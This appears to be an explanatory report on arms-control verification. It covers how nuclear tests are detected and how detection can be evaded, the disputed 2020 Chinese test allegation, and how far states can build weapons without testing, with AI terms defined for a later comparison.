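# Arms control when weapons tests can be seen but production cannot, and how the distinction applies to AI

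## What is the difference between seeing a test and seeing production?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may test, build, keep or use. A state decides which limits to accept based partly on what it can find out about the other side. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through rock, and seismometers in other countries record them. A workshop that assembles nuclear warheads may look like any other building from outside. Partly because of this difference, several Cold War treaties restricted explosions or missile flights but left much of the manufacturing unrestricted. Researchers now ask whether anything similar could work for artificial intelligence (AI).

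South Africa's secret nuclear programme had both a visible test site and a hidden workshop. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes the programme, drawing on Kelley's work as an inspector for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1975 and 1976 crews sank two test shafts, 391 and 215 metres deep, at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. The engineers planned a dry run for September 1977, with a device that held no enriched uranium. The drilling alone revealed the planned test when a Soviet reconnaissance satellite spotted it, and Moscow alerted Washington. That September a small aeroplane flew over the site. By the next evening the test party had orders to leave, and it dismantled the site overnight without having set off an explosion.

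Most of South Africa's usable bombs came from the Circle facility, which had two fairly small buildings. The main one covered about 5,000 square metres. The builders put it in a hollow in the middle of a large vehicle-testing ground, whose roads and speedways stand out in overhead pictures and served as cover for the bomb works. Other parts of production were much harder to hide. The uranium enrichment plant at Pelindaba had seven tall stacks for burning off hydrogen, which were easy to see from public roads, and its size drew attention abroad. Although the bomb workshop was hidden, most analysts in the 1980s assumed that South Africa had a weapons programme, which the government admitted only in 1993.

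### What each stage of a weapons programme gives away

A weapons programme moves roughly from research to laboratory trials, field tests, production and deployment, though the stages overlap and a state can skip some of them.

Research leaves traces in publications, purchases and talk, and other specialists are often best placed to notice them. Kelley describes how two employees at Somchem, a South African ammunition plant, worked out from the Circle team's technical questions that the team was designing a more advanced type of bomb. They speculated about it in public until the government briefed them and bound them to secrecy.

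A laboratory test may leave no outside trace. In 1979 South African engineers checked their bomb design on a tabletop in an ordinary building, where no satellite or seismometer could have detected the experiment. An operator used a metre stick to push one piece of uranium towards another while a neutron counter ticked, and stopped short of a chain reaction. The experiment was reckless, but it confirmed the computer predictions.

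A field test, meaning a trial of a weapon or prototype outside the laboratory, releases energy or sends an object a long way. Depending on the weapon, other states can detect ground shaking, a flash of light, radioactive debris, the heat of a rocket's exhaust or the radio signals of a missile in flight. They may also see preparations for the test, such as the drilling and trailers at Vastrap.

Visibility varies most during production. Plants that make fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) tend to be large industrial sites, but the later steps need far less room. Deployment makes weapons visible again if they sit in silos or on ships, but a state can also keep undeclared weapons in storage. *Long-range Nuclear SLCMs* (Thomas, 1989), a study of nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, therefore treats counting deployed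 missiles as a separate problem from secret production or stockpiles.

These same missiles show that tests are not always easy to see. *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), examined each stage of their life cycle. It said the factories might be indistinguishable from other light industry, but the tests were hard to see as well. A state could fly the missile at a secret site or while no satellite was overhead, fly it over less than its full range or round a racetrack course, and run the engine indoors. OTA concluded that a determined cheater could get round every test and facility on the path from factory to ship.

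Larger missiles had what OTA calls choke points, facilities that production cannot easily bypass. One was the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which did the final assembly of the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed American inspectors to be stationed at the plant's gates. Since small missiles can fly unseen and some factories are easy to watch, how easily an activity can be seen seems to depend at least as much on size and the number of possible sites as on whether it counts as a test.

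### How states watch one another

Verification means gathering evidence and using it to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. There are three main ways to gather this evidence, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes in detail in its 1985 study *Verification*.

National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites, radars, seismometers and signal interception. They do not require permission to enter another state's territory, but they depend on some restraint by the state being observed. Many treaties from the 1970s onwards therefore forbid the parties to interfere with each other's monitoring or to conceal things in order to defeat it. A state may still camouflage its forces against ordinary spying. States have often disputed where the line falls between such camouflage and forbidden concealment.

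Cooperative measures are steps the parties agree to take to make monitoring easier. They may exchange data on their forces or give notice of an event that others might misread. One state may also let another install sealed seismographs on its territory and receive their readings by satellite.

On-site inspection is a kind of cooperative measure in which inspectors examine a place with the host's consent. Inspectors can learn things that a photograph cannot show, though inspection works best at a known site. OTA estimated that inspectors sent at short notice to a suspected site would take at least several hours to arrive, which is long enough to hide illegally stored missiles.

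The equipment used to monitor a treaty depends on what the treaty restricts. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory that builds monitoring equipment, lists optical sensors on satellites for the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, seismic stations for the later limit on the size of underground tests, and a monitoring system at factory gates for the INF Treaty. Satellite sensors and seismic stations can detect a test from far away, but the factory system has to be where the missiles come out.

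Diplomats used to call satellites and listening posts "non-intrusive". SIPRI finds this odd, because by that standard one could photograph a man's house from the air, monitor his telephone and question his departing guests without intruding, so long as nobody stepped on his land. A method can collect a great deal of information even when the instrument is remote.

Analysts have to process the data from these methods, compare them with other sources and decide whether an event was a violation, and officials then decide how much it matters. A more sensitive detection system misses fewer real events but produces more false alarms. SIPRI gives the example of a treaty that forbids a change of more than 5 per cent in a missile's carrying capacity. Even when the flight is plainly visible, the available techniques might establish such a change with only about 50 per cent confidence.

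### Why some technologies are easier to control

Nearly all the technologies in question are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that this alone explains little, since states have reached agreements on many dual-use technologies and failed to reach them on others. The paper attributes the difference to two properties.

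Distinguishability is how easily military uses of a technology can be told apart from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical appearance, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, patterns of deployment, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian item into a weapon. When distinguishability is low, a state needs more information to detect cheating.

Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military enterprises. A technology with many uses and a low unit cost tends to be highly integrated. High integration creates a problem for the inspected side, because inspectors may learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. In a drone factory, for example, they may learn about other military drones or trade secrets.

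Low distinguishability makes inspection more necessary, while high integration makes it more dangerous to the host. Scoring each property as high or low gives four combinations, which the authors tested on 24 technologies. They included anything states had used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, from firearms to cyber weapons, but excluded components and means of production. They split five technologies into two periods because the scores changed over time, which made 29 episodes.

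| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | "Permissive zone", 2 episodes: agreements in both | "Detection constraint", 6 episodes: agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| **High integration** | "Disclosure constraint", 16 episodes: agreements in all, some of them terms that victors imposed; monitoring mostly from outside or by restricted inspection | "Dead zone", 5 episodes: one agreement, on biological weapons, without verification provisions |

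Long-range rockets are the paper's best example, because military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both as part of a proposed missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. The purpose of spacecraft, however, became harder to identify. Early satellites had narrow, recognisable purposes, but later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly.

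Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology determines the outcome. They grade 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral, based on their reading of case histories and not on a statistical test. In the rocket case, other things changed too: the superpowers had been through the Cuban missile crisis, their forces had become more equal, and satellites had improved. On the satellites, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed the new clarity to physical differences between the rockets and hardly at all to better cameras, which is decent evidence for one mechanism in one case.

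Other entries are weaker. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology receive the same scores. Both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, a narrow military role and wide civilian use. Yet chemical technology is placed in the zone where agreement is difficult but possible, and biotechnology in the dead zone. The reason given for chemicals is that the weapons had only a niche military role, but by the same scores this is also true of biological weapons. This suggests that the known outcomes helped to sort the two. Motor vehicles count as strong support, although the summary of results records no agreement on them and no consideration of one, perhaps because nobody wanted a treaty.

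In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but leave them out of their 24 cases. They reason that states had little to gain from mutual limits on these technologies, so counting the absence of treaties as evidence would make their theory look stronger than it is. The exclusion is fair, but it means that the dataset contains no test of an agreement on computing hardware. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but they base this forecast on their theory.

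The dataset gives each technology one score for a period of years, so it was not built to capture how observability also varies between the stages of a single programme. Its "nuclear" score covers the capacity to make fissile material, which is hard to distinguish from a civilian fuel industry. An underground nuclear explosion is far more conspicuous. Negotiators who cannot agree on how to monitor an enrichment plant may still be able to agree on how to monitor a test site.

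Even then, observers who see an event may not know its purpose. The stated aim of South Africa's programme was at first to make explosives for mining. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a separate treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, because a blast meant for engineering could otherwise have served as a weapons test.

### Testing, producing and possessing

A ban on testing a weapon leaves states free to make and keep it. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it allows them underground and does not limit the number of warheads. To check compliance with a test ban, a state needs to be able to detect tests.

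A ban on production stops additions to a stockpile but can leave the existing stockpile in place. Verifying the ban means monitoring an activity that may go on for years at many sites, some perhaps unknown.

A ban on possession covers the weapons themselves but may still allow the means of making them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them produce fissile material if they accept safeguards. These are the accounting, measurements and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Possession is also the hardest of the three to disprove, because a finished weapon can sit idle in storage. OTA concluded that no foreseeable monitoring system could detect a covert stockpile of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, though monitoring could force a cheater to move the work to secret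 facilities.

Treaties often combine these restrictions. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans both production and stockpiling, and the INF Treaty eliminated existing missiles and banned new ones.

### Four terms from AI

Compute means either the computing hardware used for AI or the amount of calculation that hardware performs. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

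A training run is the computation that produces or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers usually follow a large first run with smaller ones that adjust the model's behaviour or add skills.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers or computer programs. It does not change the model's parameters. A trained model may run inference for millions of users.

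An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The testers choose tasks, run the model on them and score the results. For example, an evaluation might measure whether a model can find flaws in software or whether it refuses to help with a crime.

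## How is a nuclear explosion detected, and how small a test can be missed?

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks on a test ban in 1958, they meant to ban underground nuclear explosions as well. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allows them, largely because the three countries could not agree on how to check for underground tests.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

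A nuclear explosion in the air releases radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders. An explosion in the sea makes a sound that travels thousands of kilometres, and satellites can detect explosions in space. If the explosion is underground, the rock can trap the debris. Other countries may then have only seismic waves as evidence, and earthquakes also produce seismic waves.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to study whether anyone could verify a complete test ban. According to the National Academies' history of the talks, *Nuclear Test Bans*, they proposed 160 to 170 staffed stations on land and ten ships. They expected this network, together with on-site inspections, to detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

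The US delegation soon cast doubt on the estimate. Data from newer American tests roughly doubled the estimated size of the smallest explosion the network could tell from an earthquake. American studies had also found that a state could hide a test by setting off its bomb during a large earthquake or in a huge underground cavity. In theory, the cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more. The Soviet delegation dismissed these findings as an effort to prevent agreement, while American opponents of a ban took them as proof that nobody could verify one.

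In 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed a test ban limited to what instruments could verify, which would have left underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75 legal. The proposal set the limit by magnitude rather than explosive yield because the same bomb shakes the ground by different amounts in different rock. Such a deal seemed within reach until that May, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the planned Paris summit collapsed.

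Both sides expected inspectors to resolve unidentified events by visiting the site. Their main dispute became how many visits to allow each year. A 1961 American draft provided for 12 to 20 in the Soviet Union, depending on the number of unidentified events, but Moscow would accept only three. By 1963 President Kennedy had come down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, reportedly because he mistakenly believed Washington would accept that. Some participants thought five was the logical outcome, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it.

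Five inspections might not have been enough to save the wider treaty. The Soviet Union had offered to host three sealed automatic seismic stations, but the United States wanted eight to ten. The two governments also disagreed widely about how an inspection would work once a team had arrived.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections, claiming that the West would use them to spy, and said he would accept a ban on tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the treaty in ten days. The treaty has no verification provisions because both sides thought their national technical means were good enough. Underground tests remained legal as long as the radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country's borders.

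### From 150 kilotons to a complete ban

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. To check this limit, analysts had to convert a seismic signal into kilotons, a step that the 1960 proposal had avoided. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating stalled the treaty in the US Senate during the Reagan administration. It did not enter into force until 1990. By then, each side had carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from the German foreign-policy institute SWP.

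Geology probably contributed to the suspicion that Soviet tests exceeded the legal limit of 150 kilotons. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives separate formulas relating magnitude to yield for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and the American one in Nevada. The same bomb registers about half a magnitude unit higher in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have measured about 6.1, which the Nevada formula would have converted to about 470 kilotons.

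The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere, but it is still not in force. According to the CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna, 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it. It takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

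Because China, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, general treaty law requires them not to undermine its purpose, and all three say they are observing a moratorium on tests. North Korea is the only state definitely known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026). Political support for the treaty has weakened, though. In October 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting it, and was the only country to do so.

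### How the monitoring network works

The CTBTO has been able to build its International Monitoring System even though the treaty has not entered into force. In February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating. They use four methods.

Seismic stations, which measure ground motion, matter most for detecting underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that a few stations can cover a large area. Infrasound stations help detect explosions in the atmosphere by measuring pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which are needed to show that an explosion detected by the other stations was nuclear.

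The waves from an underground explosion reach each station mixed with background noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the standard software picks them out. The software compares the average strength of the ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio of the first to the second passes a set value. Some stations are arrays, or groups of sensors spread over an area. In theory, an array's sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can be four times as sensitive as one, but the gain is smaller in practice.

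Computers at the data centre in Vienna locate the source by searching for a place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts then review the results and add events that the software missed. Small events tend to be missed because too few stations record them. The data centre found more than 5,000 events between 2003 and 2025 in a wide area around Lop Nor, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang. Kitov estimates that this list is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0.

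Analysts can detect smaller explosions by using the recording of a past event as a template and searching new data for signals of the same shape. Kitov credits this method with cutting the detection threshold by a factor of ten. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate that templates from known test sites may reveal new underground explosions of a few tonnes or less at those sites. The new event has to be close to the old one, so analysts would lose much of this advantage if a state moved its tests elsewhere.

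Detecting a seismic event is easier than telling whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which makes strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the line of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually makes stronger shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Analysts compare the strength of the two kinds of wave. They also estimate the event's depth, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill a test shaft.

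Blasts at mines and quarries could cause false alarms, but seismometers recorded only about one hundredth as many as a simple prediction suggested. Khalturin and colleagues report that industry set off about 5 million tonnes of explosives a year in the 1990s, and some experts feared that the signals would swamp any attempt to monitor a test ban. However, miners usually fire many charges in sequence, which typically produces a signal 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than one well-buried charge of the same total size.

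If the treaty were in force, a state with doubts about an event could first ask for an explanation and then request an on-site inspection. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) describes how an international team would search the area around the estimated epicentre for evidence. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) lists some of the instruments, which measure small changes in gravity and electrical resistance, or send artificial vibrations through the ground to find hidden cavities. The search depends on a good initial estimate of the location. Under the treaty, the member states rather than the CTBTO would make the final judgement about the event.

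### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its magnitude. For the test site near Semipalatinsk, Khalturin and colleagues quote this relation:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which one unit stands for a tenfold change in the size of the wave. Yield can be estimated from the formula magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons). The CTBTO says its network can identify test explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, which corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2. The event that the United States attributes to a Chinese test had a magnitude of 2.75, which by the same formula corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT.

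This assumes that the explosion was well coupled, meaning that the bomb was packed tightly into rock. In a large cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the rock carries away much less energy as seismic waves, an effect called decoupling. The strongest decoupling on record reduced the apparent yield 70-fold, according to a 2012 National Academies study that Liang summarises. If a cavity at Lop Nor had worked equally well, the true yield would have been 70 times 5.4 tonnes, or about 380 tonnes.

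The constants in the formula are uncertain and come from much larger explosions. In *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) re-analysed tests in one part of the Semipalatinsk site and found a steeper relation. The table applies four formulas to the same magnitude of 2.75.

| Formula (Y = yield in kilotons) | Well coupled | Muffled 20- to 40-fold | Muffled 70-fold |
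|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk: 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | 5 tonnes | 110–220 tonnes | 380 tonnes |
| Semipalatinsk, Howe and colleagues: 4.55 + log₁₀ Y | 16 tonnes | 320–630 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes |
| Nevada: 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | 36 tonnes | 720–1,440 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |
| Strongest signal likely in hard rock, Khalturin and colleagues: 4.64 + 0.73 log₁₀ Y | 3 tonnes | 50–100 tonnes | 180 tonnes |

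The Nevada formula is probably wrong for China. According to *Geology of the Chinese nuclear test site near Lop Nor* (1994), the rock there seems to transmit seismic energy more like the rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Choosing between the two Semipalatinsk formulas is harder. In 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off two 9-tonne chemical charges in central Kazakhstan, which registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. The first formula in the table predicts 2.9 for such a charge, and the steeper one predicts 2.5. The first therefore seems the better guide for explosions of a few tonnes, although two chemical blasts are limited evidence.

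An error in the magnitude would also change the estimate. If the true magnitude were 0.3 units higher, the first formula would give a yield two and a half times as large. The estimate of 5 tonnes is best read as a range from a few tonnes to a few tens of tonnes.

The amount of muffling is even less certain. The 70-fold reduction came from a test in a salt dome, and the 2012 study predicted only a 20- to 40-fold reduction in other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider Lop Nor suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other types of rock. The 20- to 40-fold range therefore fits the known tunnels better. The reduction also depends on the cavity's shape. A sphere works best, and Kitov estimates only about a 5- to 10-fold reduction in long,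 tunnel-like spaces.

To hide a one-kiloton test, a state would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius, by Kitov's figures. Digging it would mean removing about 33,000 cubic metres of rock unnoticed. In hard rock, radioactive gas could still escape through cracks and reveal a test that no seismometer had detected. Thick salt seals better, and the Soviet Union once hid a nuclear explosion from seismometers abroad by setting it off in a salt cavity.

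### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. He added that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with others.

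Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence on 17 February. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded the magnitude 2.75 signal. Yeaw said that the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake and that the event was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*). He would not say whether the United States had other intelligence about it (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

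The CTBTO had said on 6 February that its network detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February it reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said it could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone. Osugi finds the change unexplained, but the two statements are compatible because the second did not attribute the events to a nuclear test.

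NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, examined the signal independently and estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes if the source was a well-coupled explosion. The compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But small earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American allegation.

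Even if the event was an explosion, no public evidence shows that it was nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science, points out that a few tonnes of chemical explosive could have caused the shaking. Radioactive debris would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has announced finding any.

The location is also uncertain. The CTBTO's coordinates put both events more than 100 kilometres from the old test site and about 60 kilometres from each other, which is odd if both came from one tunnel. These coordinates deserve little weight because they rely on a single station, so the errors may be very large. The same uncertainty weakens any claim that the events took place at the test site.

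SWP's August 2026 study makes the longest case for taking the allegation seriously. It argues that an explosion followed 12 seconds later by the collapse of the cavity would account for the double signal, and that neither earthquakes nor typical mining blasts produce such a signal, but Science reports that ordinary earthquakes can also produce closely spaced jolts. SWP also places the source beneath the test site, which conflicts with the CTBTO's coordinates.

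SWP multiplies the State Department's estimate of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, which gives 200 to 400 tonnes. It treats this yield as a strong sign of a nuclear explosion, because permitted weapons experiments are much less powerful. The reasoning is close to circular, since the yield is that large only if a cavity muffled the blast, which is part of what the United States still has to prove. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive.

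Other searches have been inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but the site is large and an underground test may leave no visible mark. Kitov reprocessed the monitoring data for 21 to 23 June with the template method and found 30 possible events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most fell within a nine-hour stretch of the day, which suggests they came from mining and other industry. Analysts have not yet checked these automatic results individually, but the results indicate that small tremors are common there.

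The US government may know more than it has published. Its April 2025 compliance report did not mention the alleged Chinese tests, according to the defence news site TWZ, so either the assessment changed within a year or officials withheld it. Khomenko's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban?* cites a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that US intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of such tests. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible but does not prove that it was nuclear.

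China could do the most to resolve the question. Its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers, and the seismologist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese colleagues surely have more detailed recordings. An inspection could have looked for a cavity, but no state can demand one until the treaty is in force. The United States is trying to improve its instruments. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with chemical explosives meant to help the country recognise this kind of hidden test.

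### What counts as zero

The CTBT sets no minimum size for a banned explosion. The United States interprets it by a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In such a reaction, the neutrons from each splitting atom split more than one other atom on average, so the reaction grows. Experiments below this point are subcritical and legal. SWP counts 34 of them in Nevada since 1992 and estimates that each releases about as much fission energy as a tenth of a milligram of TNT.

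Rusten writes that the treaty's negotiators all agreed on this meaning, and cites US State Department fact sheets. Rodgers and Bermudez object that the treaty contains no agreed definition. A common understanding among negotiators helps somewhat, but a government accused of a violation could dispute it more easily than it could dispute a definition in the text.

The standard is easier to define than to verify from abroad. A slightly supercritical experiment could release only as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The Semipalatinsk formula may not hold for explosions this small, but if it did, the magnitude would be about zero, and the seismic waves would be about 600 times smaller than those of 22 June 2020, which experts disagreed about. Such a small explosion can still help a weapons designer, for instance in checking that a warhead will not go off by accident.

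The United States has accused Russia of conducting tests of roughly this kind. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield nuclear tests, and the State Department's compliance reports have repeated the charge. Russia says it is keeping to its moratorium. Seismometers abroad are of little help to either side, because they would detect nothing whether Russia was honest or was testing at very low yields.

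Neutron detectors next to an experiment could show whether it had set off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rusten proposes that the nuclear powers agree on standard detectors for their test sites, and US weapons laboratories have studied the technique for use in Nevada. The host would have to allow foreign equipment into one of its most secret sites, or at least share readings from its own equipment that other countries could trust. When the Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada site, China and Russia declined.

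## What can a state build without testing it?

A ban on nuclear explosions holds back a weapons programme only if an untested weapon is worth much less to its owner than a tested one. This is doubtful for the simplest bombs, since the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a design it had never exploded. It is much more plausible for the compact hydrogen bombs that long-range missiles carry.

### Confidence, design by design

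In 1997 the physicist Richard Garwin ranked nuclear weapon designs by how much a state could trust them without a test explosion. The Arms Control Association published his analysis as *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*. The table gives his judgements for a state that has never had nuclear weapons.

| Design | How it works | Confidence without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-type | A propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another | Reasonable |
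| Simple implosion | Explosives squeeze plutonium or highly enriched uranium from all sides | Somewhat less, and the weapon is harder to build |
| Boosted fission | A small amount of fusion fuel inside a fission bomb increases its yield | Lower still |
| Two-stage thermonuclear (hydrogen bomb) | A fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage | Very little |

Garwin was ranking weapons by how confident a government could be in them without testing them. An untested hydrogen bomb might work, but its owner could not be sure that it would.

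He was fairly sceptical even about simple implosion weapons, writing that "real organizations of real people would not have much confidence" in a stockpile of untested ones. Five years later a National Academies committee was less sceptical. According to Mian's 2016 article on the test ban, *A step toward what?*, the committee thought newcomers could have reasonable confidence in simple implosion weapons as well as gun-type ones. The committee thought they could also build, with somewhat less confidence, a much lighter plutonium bomb like one that American fighter aircraft carried in the early 1950s.

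The historical cases mostly support the committee. Los Alamos, the wartime American weapons laboratory, began work on the gun design in April 1943 and had a uranium bomb ready for use by early May 1945. That June, a group of project scientists led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on a city. Mian points out that they expressed no worry in their report that the bomb might fail in front of the audience.

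Plutonium was harder to use because a gun could not bring the pieces together fast enough. Los Alamos dropped the gun design for plutonium in July 1944 and turned to implosion. The designers were much less sure of implosion than of the gun, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The United States used the same design on Nagasaki three weeks later.

South Africa completed six gun-type weapons between 1979 and 1989 and never detonated one. Its engineers relied on computer codes, scale models and flight trials in which natural uranium replaced enriched uranium, so no chain reaction could occur. The weapons were smaller and lighter than the Hiroshima bomb. South Africa later dismantled them, so no one can now test whether they would have worked.

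Pakistan's case is stronger evidence because its bomb used implosion. By 1995, after years of trials without fissile material, the Pakistani air force had concluded that an F-16 could drop the untested weapon. Pakistan did not set off a nuclear explosion until May 1998, a few weeks after Indian tests, and Mian thinks it might never have done so if India had not tested. His dates come from a semi-official history of the programme, which may be somewhat flattering.

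Hydrogen bombs, by contrast, were developed through extensive testing. In 1949 a panel of scientists advising the US government gave better than even odds of building one within five years, but warned that it might take many tests. The United States eventually carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, 890 of them for weapon design and development. Garwin says the United States usually ran about six tests for each new model of weapon, while France reportedly ran 22.

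Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the test ban, argues in the association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that a state would probably not trust two-stage warheads light enough for long-range missiles without several test explosions of multiple kilotons. Monitors would very likely detect explosions that large. Under a test ban, a newcomer can therefore still build a bomb that an aircraft can drop, but will find it hard to go much further.

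### How experienced states keep old weapons working

The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Since then it has maintained its arsenal through stockpile stewardship, a programme of inspection, experiments and computer simulation. The heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces must assess the weapons every year and report to the president and Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

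Most of the work is fairly ordinary maintenance, which nuclear states have always done largely without explosions. When Garwin wrote, the United States was recalling 11 weapons of each type every year. Technicians X-rayed them, took them apart and tested the pieces. A typical weapon has about 4,000 parts, and technicians can test every part outside the nuclear package. They can also fly a missile with an inert warhead and check every step until the explosives would fire.

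Scientists have to rely on indirect evidence for the nuclear package. In subcritical experiments, they use explosives to shock small amounts of plutonium, too little to sustain a chain reaction, and measure how the metal behaves. They also use machines that produce pressures and temperatures comparable to those in a nuclear explosion. *On The Future of Nuclear Testing in America* (Spaulding, 2023) describes how the results feed into detailed computer models of a weapon. The laboratories then compare results with data from tests before 1992, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. A country with a thousand old tests can check its models against far more cases than a country with six.

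Simulation is most useful when inspectors find a flaw. Most weapons are symmetrical around an axis, like an American football, so a computer can model them in two dimensions. A crack or a warped part breaks the symmetry, so the model needs three dimensions. Garwin estimated that this would take at least a thousand times as much computing power.

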